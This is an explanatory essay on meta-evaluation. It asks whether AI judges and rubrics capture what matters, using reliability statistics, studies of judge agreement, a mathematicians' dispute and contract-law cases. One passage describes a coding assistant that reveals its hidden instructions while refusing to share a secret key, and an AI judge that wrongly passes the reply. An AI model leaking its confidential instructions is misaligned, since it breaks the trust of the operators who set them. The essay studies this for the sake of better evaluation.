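# Meta-evaluation: checking whether criteria capture what matters when AI does the grading

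## Criteria, rubrics and AI judges

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation. It now matters in practice because language models grade a great deal of work, much of it produced by other language models, against written lists of requirements. Someone checking such a grader can ask whether it applied the list correctly and whether the list was the right one to apply. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other.

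In an invented case, a woman who has lost her housing benefit asks an AI system for a letter of appeal. She pastes in the council's decision, which gives her until Friday to appeal, and says her doctor's supporting note will take three weeks. The system writes the letter but advises her to wait for the note before sending it. A second AI system then grades the reply against four requirements: the letter must explain why the decision was wrong, identify the decision by date and reference number, ask for a specific remedy, and fit on one page. The grader correctly reports that the reply meets all four, but if the woman follows the advice, she will miss the deadline and lose her appeal.

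Each of the four requirements is a *criterion*, a written statement of something that work must contain, do or avoid, which a judge marks as met or not met. A *rubric* is a set of criteria for a task, usually with *weights*, numbers that set how much each criterion counts towards a score. An *AI judge* is a language model that decides whether work meets given criteria, or which of two pieces of work is better. The woman's *interest* is what she stands to gain or lose from the reply. She has an interest in appealing on time whether or not the rubric mentions it.

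Usage varies a little. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a single criterion a "rubric". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for this kind of grading, also allows criteria with several levels and a third verdict for work that doesn't contain enough information to decide. Most of what follows needs only criteria that are either met or not met.

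A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit, they are structured, a judge can consider them one at a time, and independent judges can verify them. These properties all concern the form of the list, so a rubric can have all four and still leave out something important, as the appeal letter rubric leaves out the deadline.

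### The weighted score

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the work meets, divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch use in their experiments, is scored this way. It has 931 criteria across 65 questions, weighted from 1 for a welcome extra to 3 for a core finding.

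Suppose the appeal letter's four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a different system had also answered the woman. Its reply warns her about Friday and tells her to send the doctor's note later, but its letter is a page and a half long.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply that advises waiting | Reply that warns about Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the decision was wrong | 4 | met | met |
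| Identifies the decision by date and number | 3 | met | met |
| Asks for a specific remedy | 2 | met | met |
| Fits on one page | 1 | met | not met |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

The harmful reply scores higher on these four criteria. If we add a fifth criterion, with a weight of 5, that the reply must tell the woman to appeal by Friday, the same judge scoring the same replies now ranks the useful one first. The harmful reply falls to 10/15, or 0.67, and the useful one rises to 14/15, or 0.93.

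A negative weight would serve the same purpose. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract points for undesirable features the judge finds, divide the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. With a penalty of 5 for advice that would make the appeal late, the harmful reply scores (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 and the useful one still scores 0.9.

Either repair works, but only once somebody has noticed that the deadline matters, and calculating the score won't reveal this. The divisor includes only the weights of the listed criteria, so a response that meets every listed criterion scores 1.0, regardless of how much of what matters to the woman is on the list.

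### From exact answers to rubrics

A grader needs no rubric for a task with one right answer, such as a sum. A short program can compare the answer with the key, and it can also check mechanical requirements such as a word limit. Translation and summarising have no single right answer, and for years researchers relied on formulas that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a person. The best known is BLEU, which scores translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. This was an early instance of the central complaint in meta-evaluation, that a score can fail to capture what matters.

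*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) says researchers turned to language models as judges because formulas of this kind often track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks, and because human graders are expensive. At first the models mostly gave a single overall verdict. Chen and colleagues date the move to explicit criteria to the years up to 2023. The idea comes from schools and universities, where teachers had long graded essays this way. Lists of criteria have since become very large. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each.

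Developers now use rubric scores to train systems as well as to test them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a scheme in which the reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, and training adjusts the model to raise it. An omission in a rubric can therefore affect both the model's scores and its behavior.

### Two senses of "meta-evaluation"

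In machine-learning papers, "meta-evaluation" mostly means comparing an automatic grader with human raters. In an early example, *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues collected human judgments of translations in eight language pairs and measured how well automatic scores correlated with them. Silva and colleagues describe the same practice for AI judges and give accuracy, correlation and Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance) as the standard statistics.

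Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges grade the same reports by the same ResearcherBench criteria. OpenAI's research assistant scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with the other. The judges ranked the three systems under test in the same order, but they agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts.

*RubricEval* applies the check one criterion at a time. Pan and colleagues assembled 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's response and one criterion, and asked AI judges whether the response met the criterion. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that many benchmarks had used as their judge, reached a balanced accuracy of 56% on the harder cases. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 85%.

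AI models largely produced the labels used here as the standard of comparison. Four models voted on each criterion, and where they kept disagreeing, two AI "meta-judges" settled the label. One of the two meta-judges was o3, so its high score on the harder cases partly measures its agreement with itself. Two people who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

Pan and colleagues took their criteria from existing benchmarks because people had written or verified all of the criteria. That is reasonable for a study of judges, but it means the study doesn't evaluate the criteria themselves. The procedure also drops any case on which the two meta-judges still disagree. Some of those cases presumably involve badly worded criteria, which someone evaluating the criteria would want to examine.

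The term "meta-evaluation" predates this use and originally had a broader meaning. Michael Scriven, a philosopher who worked on the theory of evaluation, recalls in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009) that he invented it after the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, asked for his help. The institute had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and could not compare the results. Scriven published his first article on meta-evaluation in 1969.

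Scriven says a complete meta-evaluation has five parts. Four cover what a statistician might expect, namely the data-gathering, design, analysis and conclusions. The fifth is "values-validation", which can mean going back to establish what the people concerned need. He thought needs assessment was very often the weakest point of an evaluation. He also warned that a reviewer who fixes a report's problems line by line may never notice that the evaluator "has focused on the wrong thing entirely". In his example, a meta-evaluator should expect an official evaluation of the conduct of a military invasion to consider whether the troops ought to be there at all, or at least to justify leaving that question out.

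Daniel Stufflebeam, an education researcher who led the development of professional standards for evaluators, turned the idea into a working method. *Meta-Evaluation* (Stufflebeam, 1974) proposed eleven tests for an evaluation. One was reliability, and he noted that a set of judges can give reproducible findings and still be heavily biased. Another was scope, and his example of a failure was Michigan's state assessment programme. The programme was meant to find out the educational needs of the state's students, but it mainly produced reading and mathematics results for two grades, with little about motivation or emotional stability and nothing about science, art or music, so its data could be accurate and still fall well short of its purpose.

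Stufflebeam also describes a case in which the choice of criterion decided the result. A team of evaluators had to compare ways of educating migrants' children. Experts in the field wanted the option that would most improve reading and arithmetic, while the migrants wanted the one that would best help their children find a place in society. One option, a boarding school in the desert, did well by the experts' criterion but was a disaster by the migrants'. Full integration into ordinary classrooms had the opposite results. Even a grader that made no errors would have recommended either option, depending on whose criterion it used. The evaluators used both criteria and looked for further options.

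*The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001) describes a 1995 review that made both checks. Stufflebeam and two colleagues examined how Teach For America, which places graduates in inner-city schools, decided which trainees to recommend for teacher certification. The process was close to what AI graders do now. Each trainee submitted a portfolio, two assessors scored it independently by fixed rubrics, and a third resolved any large disagreement. The reviewers analysed how far the assessors agreed and asked whether the assessment's design was adequate, in particular whether it captured the trainees' effect on their pupils.

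Their overall verdict was favourable, but they recommended less hurried training for the assessors and a stronger assessment of how much the pupils learned. The first recommendation concerns the judges, while the second concerns a weakness in what the portfolios and rubrics measured, which would have remained even if the assessors had agreed perfectly.

### When only the judge has passed

AI judges can now compare very well with human raters. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge on 29,511 verdicts from HealthBench, where two to five physicians had marked whether each reply met a given criterion. The model agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672 (1 would be perfect agreement).

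That is a strong result about the judge, but the physicians in this comparison only assessed whether a reply met a given criterion. The figure of 0.698 would be the same if the list of criteria omitted what mattered most to the patient. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, which is some reason to trust the criteria, but that reason doesn't depend on how well the judge performs.

*GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups of people, takes agreement between its AI judge and experts as confirmation that its rubric captures correctness. In the paper's meta-evaluation of the judge, experts scored 100 responses without seeing the judge's marks, and the scores from GPT-5, the best of three candidate judges, correlated with theirs at 0.76. This agreement supports the paper's conclusion only if the experts scored by a standard of their own. If they used the same rubric,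 a high correlation shows that they and the judge interpreted it similarly, and both would miss anything the rubric omits.

Overall ratings by people can better reveal gaps in the criteria, because a rater who is free to mark down a reply for any reason may react to something that no criterion mentions. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, partly takes this approach. It had people rate whole pieces from 1 to 5, then tested whether the AI judge chose the piece in each pair that people had rated higher. But the raters had first trained on written guidelines, so the comparison could easily have missed anything absent from both the guidelines and the judge's instructions.

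The machine-learning kind of meta-evaluation is still worthwhile. Scriven held that a partial meta-evaluation is better than none, and a rubric is of little use if the judge misapplies it. But in the case of the woman with the housing appeal, the judge made no errors. When an AI judge correctly reports that work meets every criterion, what reason is there to believe the work serves the people who depend on it, and how would anyone find out if it didn't?

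## Why a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone used AI judges. A test of anxiety or intelligence produces a number, but nobody can directly check whether that number is right. Psychologists therefore separated a score's reliability from its validity and worked out how far one depends on the other.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent judgments of the same work give the same result. The classical theory of testing makes this exact. It splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$, the average that the same work would receive over very many repetitions of the measurement, and an error $E$ that varies from one repetition to the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in true scores:

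$$r_{XX} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

"True score" is a misleading name, because it only means the average result of the procedure. In the housing case, the reply that told the woman to wait has a true score of 1.0 on the original four criteria, because an accurate judge would give it 1.0 every time.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its users think it measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered qualities that have no agreed standard to compare a test with. They proposed that researchers state how the quality should relate to things they can observe, then check whether the test scores behave that way. They also held that researchers validate an inference from the scores, not the test itself. In his 1989 chapter "Validity", Samuel Messick extended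 this to the actions people base on scores, defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support those inferences and actions. By that definition, the four-criterion score could be a valid measure of whether an appeal letter is well put together and still be a bad basis for deciding what to tell the woman.

### A ceiling with no floor

Let $Y$ be what we care about, such as how well each reply serves the person who asked for it. Suppose the errors in the score are random, meaning that they are unrelated to both $T$ and $Y$. They then add nothing to the covariance between the score and $Y$, but they do spread the scores out more widely, which dilutes the correlation:

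$$\operatorname{corr}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}(T,Y)\,\sqrt{r_{XX}}$$

No correlation can be greater than 1, so the score's correlation with $Y$ cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can't correlate above 0.7 with anything, and a reliability of 0.81 raises the limit to 0.9.

The table shows what happens under that limit. Each of the last three columns supposes a different relationship between the true score and $Y$.

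| Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Actual, if corr(T,Y) = 0.9 | Actual, if corr(T,Y) = 0.3 | Actual, if corr(T,Y) = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Doubling the reliability from 0.49 to 0.98 multiplies the score's correlation with what matters by about 1.4. If the criteria capture little of what matters, the correlation rises only from 0.21 to 0.30. If they reward the wrong thing, a more reliable judge makes the score a slightly worse guide. In this example, an unreliable judge with good criteria (0.63) does far better than a nearly perfect judge with poor ones (0.30).

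These numbers are made up, and nobody knows corr(T,Y) for a new rubric. But the example shows why evidence about the judge can't replace evidence about the criteria.

### How much of the agreement is chance

A case for trusting an AI judge usually starts from the percentage of verdicts on which it agrees with people. Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose a person and an AI judge each mark 100 replies against one criterion:

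| | Person: met | Person: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Judge: not met | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 replies, which sounds good. But each of them answers "met" 90% of the time, and two graders who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. *Cohen's kappa* takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

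$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two graders agree (88%), and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance (82%). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real weakness in the judge, which caught only four of the ten replies that the person failed. If each grader had passed half of the replies, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

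In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made this correction for 21 AI judges, using about 541,000 judgments from March and April 2026. They tested the judges on MT-Bench (2,391 pairs of answers with experts' preferences between them), JudgeBench (350 items labeled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer). On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The average drop from raw agreement to kappa was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, compared with 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench.

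Chance probably explains only a small part of the drop that Norman and colleagues report on MT-Bench, from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48. A judge can answer A, B or tie, and they put chance agreement at about one in three. Correcting for that would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement percentage excludes every pair that people called a tie. If their kappa includes those pairs, much of the remaining drop comes from judges and people disagreeing about which answers are equally good, which is a less serious failing than preferring the worse answer.

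The differences between judges seem more important than the drop. On JudgeBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.84, and the weakest judge had 0.27. Doing well on one benchmark was also a poor guide to doing well on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for matching people's preferences would have had a judge that was bad at recognising correct answers.

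### Consistent and biased

Another common check is to ask the judge the same question again. Norman and colleagues gave most of the judges the same pairs three to five times, at a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and also swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test–retest reliability, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench items. Its verdicts hardly ever changed when the question stayed the same, so noise can't explain these changes, and the model was favouring answers for their position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker form of the same bias, with a test–retest reliability of 0.988.

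In the classical formula, a judge's stable preference for one position counts as part of the true score $T$ when the order never changes, because it recurs at every repetition. This makes the judge look more reliable. If the order varies between repetitions, the same preference counts as error. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the report states what varied between repetitions.

The better judges mostly avoid this problem. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench items. A preference for longer answers, an older complaint about AI judges, was close to zero for all 21 judges, though Norman and colleagues tested only one form of prompt. They also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so these results may not apply to the same models with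 reasoning on.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Grading with a rubric means deciding whether a piece of work meets a criterion, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. Pan and colleagues found GPT-4o barely better than guessing at judging criteria on their harder cases, but AI models produced most of the labels in that study. Peng, Qi and colleagues' *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used human labels throughout, and much longer work. Its 2,458 cases come from research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and from logs of AI coding sessions averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the disagreements.

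The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work met and on criteria that it didn't. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and the human annotators 94.5%. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. *MeditronFO* also found that a model agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI judges can apply a clear criterion about as accurately as people can. Weaker models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on the research reports, which is close to guessing.

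In particular, the leading judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, the criterion was that a coding assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule that forbade sharing it. The AI judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human label was a fail because the assistant had revealed the instruction.

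Judges with similar scores tended to make different mistakes. Among three of the strongest, the errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Adding a judge from another developer would presumably catch more mistakes. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding session into a single request to save money, every model they tried became less accurate, often by ten points or more.

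These results also depend on the choice of criteria. Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information when nothing fixes the date. Accuracy is likely to be lower with an unvetted rubric.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, looked at numerical grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts. On 235 school essays, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed the experts' grades by an average of 13.4% of the scale. Three administrative assistants, who graded a sample of the essays after a short training module, missed by 15.9%. On biology answers, the model's error was 12.0%, compared with 18.7% for three non-expert graders, but the difference was not statistically significant after Dev and colleagues allowed for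 differences between individual graders. The human sample is very small and the models are now old, so the report supports only the modest conclusion that a cheap AI grader could already match non-experts on these tasks.

Dev and colleagues' result on narrower criteria is harder to interpret. They had an AI model break the experts' rubrics into weighted sub-criteria, and an algorithm set the weights to fit AI-generated examples. On a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. On essays, it raised GPT-4o's error from 11.9% to 15.5% and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

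One explanation is that judges apply narrow criteria badly, though the results on agent outputs suggest otherwise. It seems at least as likely that the new sub-criteria and weights captured less of what the experts had been grading for. The error figure doesn't separate these two explanations. The biology test is a useful comparison because experts had written its separate items themselves. Checking those items one at a time reduced the error for all three smaller models and raised it slightly for the two larger ones.

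### When more than one answer is reasonable

All of these comparisons assume that each case has one right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a case doesn't have one. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a careful rater may think both answers reasonable, but most studies make the rater pick one.

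Forcing raters to choose one answer can hide agreement. Suppose a person and an AI judge both think a comment could be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic", but in such cases the person tends to pick "not toxic" and the judge "toxic". The study records a disagreement even though they see the comment the same way. Forced choices can also hide whether raters disagree with each other. If 60% say "not toxic" and 40% say "toxic", the group may be split between two firm opinions, or everyone may find both answers acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the ratings can't distinguish these cases unless raters have a separate option for each combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" with instructions on when to use it.

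The way raters are allowed to answer can change which judge looks best. In one toxicity example, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges when raters could give every answer they thought reasonable, but seventh when they had to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when raters had to choose one answer, but it was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's decisions about which comments to filter out.

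The human data in this comparison are partly hypothetical. People had only been asked for forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied that rate over the range they had measured in AI judges. Across 11 rating tasks, relying on the usual agreement measures led to worse judges being chosen as the assumed rate went up. This is strong evidence that rankings can change in this way, but weaker evidence of how often they do. As a remedy, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough in the experiments to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

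Present evidence supports calling an AI judge reliable when a strong recent model checks one clear criterion at a time and the evidence it needs is in the work being graded. Much rubric grading meets these conditions. The exceptions include small models that are sensitive to the order of answers, judges that handle many criteria in one pass over a long record, and criteria that reasonable people interpret differently. Better models may not help much with such ambiguous criteria, because the wording leaves the verdict open.

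### When the check is as good as certain

Mathematics shows what grading would look like without these problems. A person or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a program can then check that each step follows from the previous ones. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. After that, the only criterion is whether the proof is correct, and the result of the check is virtually certain. The check's reliability is effectively 1, so the highest correlation it could have with any other measure is also effectively 1.

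On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using open mathematical problems as a benchmark. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems a week earlier. The medallists argued in their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for what mathematicians mainly want, which is to understand the ideas involved. They did not dispute that AI could now solve major problems.

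The medallists argue that solving a famous mathematical problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can now supply the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

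In the formula's terms, the medallists are saying that corr(T,Y) has fallen. A correct proof is now weaker evidence that anyone understands something new. Inferring understanding from a solution was sound while people did the solving, but it needs new evidence now that machines do. The same could happen to a rubric that teachers developed for students' essays once an AI system writes the essays.

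Two other mathematicians replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the point but finds it strange to blame machines for output when universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. His criticism of the profession is fair, but it hardly counts against the medallists' diagnosis, since it suggests that the proxy was already causing problems before AI.

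Gowers (2026) gives a better reply in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, accepts that people learn from working on problems whether or not they solve them. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. But he rejects the idea that understanding is the proper goal for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

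If Gowers is right, how well a checked proof measures success depends partly on whose purposes it is meant to serve, much as the choice of school in Stufflebeam's example depended on whether one asked the experts or the migrants. The check may give mathematicians nearly everything they need if they want to know whether a theorem is true, but a correct proof that nobody can follow does little to help them understand why it is true. Gowers also suspects that most of the signatories care more about what mathematicians understand collectively than about what any individual understands. His reply doesn't resolve that concern, because confirming every step of a proof doesn't show whether other people can learn from it.

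## Contracts: meeting the terms and serving the parties

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer or an AI judge can check the draft against a list of the clauses it ought to contain, but a draft that passes may still be a bad deal for the client. After they sign, the check is whether each party has kept to the contract's terms, and one party can break a term without doing the other any obvious harm.

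### A draft with every clause in it

Suppose an online furniture shop pays a supplier £3,000 a month to run its website and take its orders, and asks an AI system to draft the agreement. An AI judge checks the draft for eight clauses, covering services, fees, termination, confidentiality, data protection, liability, governing law and disputes. The draft has all eight, so it scores 1.0. The liability clause caps what the supplier can owe the shop at the fees for the previous twelve months.

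That cap is 12 × £3,000 = £36,000. In the weeks before Christmas, the shop makes about £40,000 a week in profit. If the website failed for two weeks in December, the shop would lose £80,000 in profit and might spend another £30,000 rebuilding its order records. It could recover £36,000 of this £110,000 loss and would have to bear the remaining £74,000, or 67%.

A ninth criterion requiring a cap of at least £110,000 would have caught this. But the supplier might agree to the higher cap and add a sentence excluding lost profits, as suppliers often do. The shop could then recover only the £30,000 it spent on its records.

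| | Original draft | Higher cap, lost profits excluded | Higher cap, lost profits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight required clauses | met | met | met |
| Cap of at least £110,000 | not met | met | met |
| Amount the shop can recover | £36,000 | £30,000 | £110,000 |
| Uncovered loss | £74,000 | £80,000 | £0 |

The second draft meets all nine criteria and leaves the shop £6,000 worse off than the draft that failed. A tenth criterion could forbid the exclusion, but a right to £110,000 is worth little if the supplier has no money and no insurance. The price of full cover matters too. If such a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, the uncovered £74,000 costs the shop an average of £3,700 a year. Paying the supplier an extra £2,000 a year for full cover would then be sensible, but paying an extra £10,000 probably wouldn't be, unless one bad December would close the shop.

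The criterion would be better written as a result: after a two-week failure in December, the shop must be able to recover at least £100,000. This would detect both the low cap and the exclusion. But writing it requires knowing when the shop makes its money, and that information isn't in the draft.

AI systems do write caps like this one. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four small models on drafting contract clauses. The best of the four, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, wrote a clause that limited the supplier's liability to the fees paid, with no exception for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property.

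### The wrong pipe

*Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 New York case that most American lawyers study in law school, presents the opposite problem. Kent, a wealthy lawyer, hired Jacob & Youngs to build a country house for about $77,000. The specifications called for wrought iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". Months after moving in, Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. By then most of it was inside the walls. When the builders refused his architect's order to replace it, Kent withheld the last payment of $3,483.46.

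An accurate judge would have to mark the pipe criterion as not met. The court split four to three on what should follow, and ordered Kent to pay. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the builders had substantially performed the contract and that their mistake was trivial and innocent. Kent could deduct any value the house lost because of the wrong brand, which Cardozo put at "nominal or nothing", but not the cost of replacing the pipe. Goldberg (2015), in *Rethinking Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, found in the trial record that Kent had at first counterclaimed for 10,000 dollars, which gives some idea of that cost.

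In the extracts that Whitney's *Case brief* reprints for an economics course, Cardozo says that builders have no general licence to install whatever they consider just as good, and that anyone who deliberately breaks a term must accept the penalty. In other cases, a court has to consider what the term was for, what the owner hoped to get from it, why the builder departed from it and how harsh enforcing it would be.

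The builders offered to prove that the pipe matched Reading pipe in quality, weight and price, but the trial judge excluded the evidence. Goldberg counts twenty times that the judge upheld an objection when their lawyer asked a witness for a fact. A jury at an earlier trial had heard the evidence and found for the builders, but the judge there set the verdict aside. It is therefore fairer to say that nobody showed any harm to Kent than that the builders proved there was none.

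In his dissent, which Cetient's *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v. Kent* gives in full, Judge McLaughlin argued for strict enforcement. At most 1,000 of the 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe met the specification, and nobody had checked any delivery after the first. More importantly, McLaughlin thought Kent was entitled to Reading pipe whatever his reason for wanting it, even if it was "a mere whim on his part". He quoted an 1858 decision that an owner who orders a plain Doric column need not accept a costlier Corinthian one. Kent warned in his brief that if the builders won, owners could be "compelled to pay for what they do not want".

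The disagreement is about what counts as an interest. If Kent's wish for a particular brand counts, the builders harmed him in a way that could not be detected by comparing market values. McLaughlin seems right that people may want things for reasons that market prices don't reflect, but his argument is weaker on the facts of this case. Goldberg thinks Cardozo saw the claim as purely strategic and believed Kent could not have explained why the brand mattered. Whitney asks his students whether an owner might put such a clause in a contract as a trap.

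The contract itself contained an easier answer. Another specification made any named brand "a standard" and required a builder who wanted to use a different one to get the architect's written approval first. Under that specification, "Reading" was a proxy that the parties named because it was easier to check than the quality they wanted. If the other pipe was equally good, the builders breached the contract only by not asking for approval.

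The contract also required the builder to replace defective work, which supported Kent's side. When the court declined to rehear the case, it said that such a term is a promise and not a condition if the defect is trivial and innocent (Counsel Stack, *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent*, 1921). An owner need not pay if the builder fails a condition, but can claim only for the damage if the builder breaks a promise. A rubric designer makes a similar choice when deciding whether work that fails one criterion should fail entirely or only lose points.

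### A clause its drafters couldn't explain

Kent could say what his pipe clause required, but the meaning of a *pari passu* clause is less clear. These clauses, named from the Latin for "with equal step", appear in bonds that governments sell to foreign investors and are supposed to ensure that creditors rank equally. In 2000 a court in Brussels read Peru's clause more broadly, to mean that Peru could not pay the creditors who had accepted new terms for its debt unless it also paid a fund that had refused those terms.

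In their 2012 book *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied what the lawyers did next. In theory, when a court misreads a standard term, lawyers rewrite it to protect their clients in later cases. Gulati and Scott went through more than a thousand government bond contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners. According to Agenda Bookshop's summary, neither party had wanted the court's result, yet the vast majority of later contracts made virtually no attempt to clarify the clause. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, most of the lawyers who drafted these contracts had no coherent and consistent account of the clause's origin, purpose or meaning.

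Gulati and Scott blame the way large law firms work, because firms under pressure to handle many deals have little time to reconsider standard wording. Their book's title comes from a lawyer quoted at the start of the first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. With software his firm had bought, a junior lawyer could enter the type of issuer and a few other details and have a standard contract in three and a half minutes.

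The neglect had consequences when investors who had rejected Argentina's debt restructuring later won a similar ruling, with an order that stopped the country from paying its restructured bonds unless it also paid those investors. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) discuss the wider danger of terms buried in standard wording that one side can later use as leverage. They think the risk that such terms will favour the borrower is especially high in markets where bonds are easily traded.

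A checklist compiled from existing bonds would have required a pari passu clause, and an AI judge would have found one in nearly every draft. Most experienced lawyers would probably have approved the checklist, since every bond they had seen contained the clause. But when drafters copy from one another, a clause can appear in a thousand contracts without each drafter having independently judged it useful. Standard wording has advantages, such as letting investors compare bonds quickly, which are a reason to keep a familiar clause but don't explain what it does.

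### What a contract leaves out

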